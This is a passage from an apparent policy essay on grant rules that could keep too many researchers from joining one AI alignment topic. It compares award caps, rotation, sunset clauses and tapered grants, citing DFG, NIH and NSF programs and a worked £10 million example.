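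If the topic had room for only 20 newcomers, no cap on awards could keep the number within that limit. With 15 awards, the total would stay at or below 20 only if 65 or fewer people applied.

The 10% figure is invented, and some of the unfunded people would have worked on the topic anyway. But the example shows what a funder would have to find out before relying on a cap. The funder could also try to weaken the signal by publishing its estimate of how many people the topic can use. If rejected applicants read that the topic has room for 20 people and that 400 applied, they have a good reason to do something else.

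Limits on applications reduce N directly. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, so a limit of one per institution would have removed at least 334 of them. This would have saved a lot of reviewing, but those applicants would still have seen the announcement. Each institution would also have had to choose one candidate, and might well have preferred an established professor to the newcomers the program wanted.

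A short first stage may do more to keep rejected applicants from becoming attached to a topic, because they hear back before doing much work on it. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer its 300-word expressions of interest within two weeks, before anyone had written a full proposal. The UK government planned to give Alignment Project applicants their first result a week after the deadline. But a short form also attracts more applicants, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

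### Rotating the topics, or the people who choose them

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, rotates the people who choose its topics by hiring program managers for fixed terms, usually three to five years. A new manager's reputation doesn't depend on her predecessor's topics, so she should find it easier to drop one that has become crowded. She may also drop a good one, because the person who understood it best has left. DARPA's record can't show how much the fixed terms contribute, since its managers also have unusual freedom to start and stop projects.

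Germany's main research funder, the German Research Foundation (DFG), rotates research topics through its Priority Programmes, each of which is a nationwide call for projects on one topic. Under the DFG's *Guidelines Priority Programme* (2025), researchers propose the topics, and the DFG's Senate chooses new ones each year. For programmes starting in 2025, the DFG chose 11 topics from 43 proposals and gave them about €72 million for their first three years, or roughly €6.5 million each before overheads.

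A topic can stay in the DFG's scheme for at most six years. If the DFG chose 11 topics every year and each ran its full term, 66 would be running at once and a sixth of them would end each year. Researchers whose topic ended could apply to other topics, including 11 new ones. A funder that replaced its whole list every six years would leave all its researchers looking for money at the same time.

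The DFG also recommends, and will pay for, a round-table discussion before anyone submits a topic, so that researchers who might join can say so. The discussion could give an early estimate of how many people a topic would attract, but it could also start a small cascade if the first people to speak are enthusiastic and others follow them.

Frequent rotation leaves anyone who has to learn a new field with less time for productive work. If a funder drops a topic after three years, someone who needs two years to learn it has one productive year, and someone who needs five never starts producing. If the topic lasts six years, the first person has four productive years and the second has one.

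A funder can avoid most of this problem by rotating only the topics open to new applicants and paying existing grantees until their projects are finished. Its money then moves to new topics more slowly. If projects last four years, dropping a topic today won't free all of its money for four years.

Rotation could also create fashions, because researchers learn from each new list what the funder now considers important. A funder that publishes a new list every two years might replace one large bandwagon with a series of small ones, and give researchers more practice at relabelling their work. Neither the DFG's rules nor its award figures show whether this has happened in Germany.

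### What survives a sunset clause

With a sunset clause, researchers know from the start that they will need other support, and the funder can't keep paying for a crowded topic out of habit. The time limit matters a great deal. The DFG funds a Priority Programme for six years, but a Collaborative Research Centre, which is a group of linked projects based at one to three universities, for up to 12. According to DFG's *Collaborative Research Centres*, the agency is spending €909 million on 257 of these centres in 2026, about 23% of its budget.

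Both German schemes include reviews before the final end date. In a recent round, the DFG approved 13 new Collaborative Research Centres and extended 25 existing ones. A Priority Programme must hold a second call halfway through, in which new projects can compete with continuing ones (Krückeberg 2025). This brings in new people without necessarily increasing the total number. But in Krückeberg's sample timetable, the DFG sends its decisions in the same year that the first period ends, so researchers whose projects aren't renewed may have only a few months to find something else.

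These DFG documents contain no figures on how much research continues after the money stops. There is more evidence from the United States.

The NIH set up its Common Fund in 2004 for research that cuts across its institutes, most of which specialise in particular diseases. It limits support for each program to between five and ten years. C&EN (2014), a chemistry magazine, reviewed the fund's first decade and found that some programs had moved to other parts of the NIH much more easily than others. The Human Microbiome Project, which studied the microbes in the human body, led to many projects that individual institutes took over. Molecular Libraries, which gave academics access to about 390,000 compounds, didn't find such support because budgets were tight.

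A third program paid for centers that combined several disciplines. Some closed when it expired in 2012, although Jeremy Berg, a former NIH institute director, said that a number of the centers had been notably successful. The program had deliberately created centers that didn't fit any one institute, so no institute at the NIH was an obvious place for them.

A sunset clause works best when another funder is ready to take over the work worth keeping, but a program for neglected alignment problems chooses its topics because other funders aren't paying for them. Unless the program persuades those funders to step in, good work will lose its funding along with bad when the program ends.

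The Common Fund hasn't applied its limit to every program. The Pioneer Award for unusually risky research dates from 2004, and NIH's *Congressional Justification FY 2027* still includes it. It belongs to a group of awards that would receive $210 million of the $515 million requested. This exception probably causes little crowding, since scientists can propose work in any area of NIH's mission. The request also includes $51 million for new initiatives, about 10% of the total.

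A review can also leave people waiting. In fiscal year 2027, the NIH intends to close out the first stage of a program on genetic differences between cells in the same body. It will decide whether to start a second stage in 2028 only after reviewing the results. The study of late NIH renewals suggests that some trainees will leave before that decision.

The best figures on what happens after a sunset clause takes effect come from the Engineering Research Centers of the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Since 1985, the NSF has funded these university centers, which work with industry, for 10 or 11 years each and then expected them to support themselves. Williams and Lewis (2010), in *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers*, surveyed the 33 centers that had reached the end of their support. By January 2010, 27 of them (82%) were still running,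 and 23 had kept all the main features of an NSF center.

That overstates how many centers survive, because NSF had already closed the weakest. The ERC Association's *9-A Overall Program Management System*, a history of the program, reports that eight of the 64 centers funded up to 2014 failed a review in their third or sixth year. At least one of the eight was too recent to belong with the 33. Even with the other seven added, 27 of 40 centers, or about two-thirds, were still running in 2010.

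More than 80% of the surviving centers had less money than before, about 62% had fewer faculty members, and 57% had fewer graduate students. The median budget was about $2 million a year, whereas NSF alone had given some centers over $4 million. One center had only $0.3 million, while another had grown to $50 million.

About two-thirds of the centers that survived the end of NSF funding told Williams and Lewis that their field or industry had since changed, and that they had started new research programs in response. This is good news for a funder worried about overshoot, because it suggests that an institution can move its people to a new topic. But most centers also did more short-term, applied work as they came to depend on industry. After a similar shift in alignment, researchers who had studied how to supervise superhuman systems might work on making commercial models more capable.

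All six centers that closed came from the first four groups NSF funded, between 1985 and 1988. Many centers of that period spent their last years applying for a second NSF award instead of looking for other money. Only three won one, and only one of the three completed another full term. Later centers took the end date more seriously, partly because NSF had begun to require a business plan for self-sufficiency. They had also had less time to fail, since support for a center that started in 1999 ended around 2009, just before the survey.

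In 2000, consultants suggested that NSF could keep funding the best centers or give the others a little core funding. NSF refused. According to the ERC Association, NSF staff had seen centers compete for second awards without offering convincing new directions, and did not want to pay them to "plow the same ground". Making one exception may also lead other grantees to wait for their own.

Three-quarters of the center directors thought NSF had been too optimistic about self-sufficiency, though 60% thought ten years was long enough to establish a center. The directors had an interest in continued funding. Williams and Lewis also measured whether centers survived, which doesn't show whether too many people had joined their fields, since a center could have survived on a crowded topic or closed on one that needed more people.

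### Tapered final grants

A taper reduces support in steps instead of ending it at once. When two of NSF's first six centers failed their third-year reviews, NSF phased out their support, cutting it by a third in each of the next two years to protect the students. It also reduced support for successful centers over their last two years, in some cases to about $1.4 million a year.

Many directors still objected to a sudden end, perhaps because a center that loses its last $1.4 million has to lay people off even if the earlier cuts were gradual. The taper also can't explain why later centers survived more often, because NSF was already reducing funding for the 1986–1988 centers when consultants studied them in 1997. Nobody compared centers that had a taper with similar ones that didn't.

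Cutting everyone's funding equally makes little sense when most of the money pays salaries, because a fellow can't live on a third of a stipend. A funder could instead stop admitting newcomers, pay the people closest to finishing in full, and reduce the number it supports each year. It could also let the others use their last months of funding to learn a different alignment topic, which would help them leave the crowded topic without leaving alignment research.

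The disadvantage of a taper is that the funder keeps spending money on a topic it thinks has too many people. The best researchers may also leave first, so the money may mostly support people who have no better options.

### Broad calls with assigned directions

A funder can announce one broad problem and give the winners different parts of it. The announcement then attracts people to the general area, and the funder decides who works on which part. Wen and colleagues' experiment with AI agents offers some support for this approach, but it is weak evidence about human researchers.

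Assigning directions is easiest when people have few commitments, as in a fellowship where mentors already propose the projects. It would be much harder with professors. The scientists Myers studied wanted a lot of extra funding for even a small change of project, so a professor who dislikes her assigned direction may turn down the award or relabel her old work to fit.

The funder also has to avoid creating too many directions. If a topic needs six researchers to sustain itself, forty researchers can sustain five directions in groups of eight, but ten directions would leave only four people in each. The funder may also choose bad directions, in which case researchers would have done better choosing for themselves.

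### What alignment programs do now

Open Philanthropy came closest to steering people away from particular topics in its 2025 call, which marked its favorite research areas with stars and those it discouraged with daggers. The daggers worked a little like a cap, but they don't seem to have marked crowded areas. One was on entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, which can hardly have been crowded. The area in which Open Philanthropy asked researchers to look beyond sparse autoencoders had neither a star nor a dagger.

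Half of the starred topics were in one cluster, adversarial machine learning, in which one team tries to make a system behave safely and another tries to make it fail. A newcomer who followed the advice to choose a starred topic had a good chance of ending up there. Open Philanthropy published no cap for any one area. It expected its priorities to change but gave no date for the next revision, so this wasn't rotation in the strict sense.

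It also judged applications as they arrived. This would have let its staff raise the bar for a topic after funding several good projects on it, which a funder can't do as easily when it makes every decision at once. But a better proposal might arrive after the money for its topic has been spent.

The Alignment Project relied on the breadth of its questions and usually offered £50,000 to £1 million per project. The UK government's summary of the call includes no limit on awards per topic. Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to develop their proposals with a research sponsor. A sponsor could easily have steered two similar projects in different directions, though nothing in the summary suggests that this was part of the job.

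In its one-off Superalignment call, OpenAI announced no cap per topic, no midterm review, and no plan for what would follow the program, such as a taper or a route to renewal.

The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, which covers AI security more broadly, has tighter terms. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes awards of £50,000 to £200,000 for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". That condition should screen out work that labs had already decided to do if reviewers can enforce it, but they mostly have to take the applicant's word. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones, so it can quickly stop paying for a failing project. However, a small nonprofit with no savings may struggle to pay its staff while it waits.

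### A £10 million program

Suppose a funder has £10 million for one neglected topic, and supporting one researcher costs £125,000 a year. It receives 400 applications.

With no special rules, the program makes 40 two-year awards and spends its whole budget. At month 24, all 40 people lose their funding, whether or not the topic is crowded.

A cap of 15 awards reduces the yearly cost to £1.875 million, so the same money lasts five years and four months. About 39 unfunded people may still join, as calculated earlier. If the topic turns out to need 25 well-supported researchers, the program will have been too small for its first two years. But the funder will still have £6.25 million after those years and can raise the cap, whereas it couldn't have taken back awards if it had started with 25.

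The funder adds a review at month 18, which gives grantees six months' notice. Few papers will have appeared by then, so reviewers would rely mainly on proposals, progress reports and duplicated projects. NSF gave more notice, since a center that failed its third-year review still had two years left on a five-year agreement.

If the review finds too many people, a taper funds ten of the 15 researchers in the third year, for £1.25 million, and five in the fourth, for £625,000. The total equals the cost of one more full year of the program.

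| Rules | People funded at once | Spent if the review finds crowding | How funding ends on a crowded topic | Support on a healthy topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | £10 million (no review) | All 40 stop after two years | Two years |
| Cap | 15 | £10 million (no review) | All 15 stop after five years and four months | Five years and four months |
| Cap and review | 15 | £3.75 million | All 15 stop after two years, with six months' notice | Five years and four months |
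| Cap, review and taper | 15 | £5.625 million | Ten continue for a third year, five for a fourth | Four full years, then the two-year taper |

When a topic is crowded, the full set of rules leaves £4.375 million for other work. If the topic is healthy, four years of full funding and a taper cost £9.375 million, leaving £625,000 for reviews.

The review will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the topic has a 30% chance of becoming crowded, and the review would detect this 70% of the time but would also close a healthy topic 20% of the time. There is then a 21% chance of correctly closing a crowded topic and a 14% chance of wrongly closing a healthy one, so 40% of closures would be mistakes. The taper makes these mistakes easier to correct, because ten people are still working on the topic in the third year and the funder can change its mind.

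The prospect of a review may drive good people away early, so the funder should state in each person's first award letter how long their funding will last even if the review goes badly. A student who needs four years to finish should be among the five whose funding lasts that long.

I would keep the cap and the taper even if the funder could not afford a careful review, because they limit the damage from a wrong guess about the topic. If I could keep only one rule, I would choose the cap where money attracts most of the newcomers, and a broader call where they come mainly because of the announcement.

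### The rules side by side

The published accounts of these programs contain no test of whether any rule prevented overshoot. NSF's surveys measured what happened to centers, the NIH never introduced its cap, and the example above is only arithmetic.

| Rule | How it should limit overshoot | Evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on awards for one topic | Fewer people can join with the funder's money | None on overshoot | Unfunded people join anyway, or the topic stays too small |
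| Cap on awards per person | Doesn't; it only spreads awards among more people | The NIH withdrew its plan before trying it | More people on a crowded topic, and less teamwork |
| Limit on applications | Fewer people prepare to enter | None on overshoot | Universities put forward safe, established candidates |
| Rotating priorities | No topic keeps its funding by default | DARPA and the DFG use versions of it, but neither case isolates its effect | Long projects suffer, and each new list starts a new fashion |
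| Sunset clause | Support ends unless the funder makes a new case for it | 27 of 33 NSF centers outlived their support, most with less money; some NIH-funded centers closed | Good work on a neglected topic finds no other funder |
| Tapered final grants | People leave gradually, with time to change topic | NSF used tapers but didn't compare them with abrupt endings | The funder keeps paying for a crowded topic |
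| Broad call with assigned directions | Newcomers spread out instead of joining one approach | One experiment with AI agents | Groups are too small, or the funder picks poor directions |
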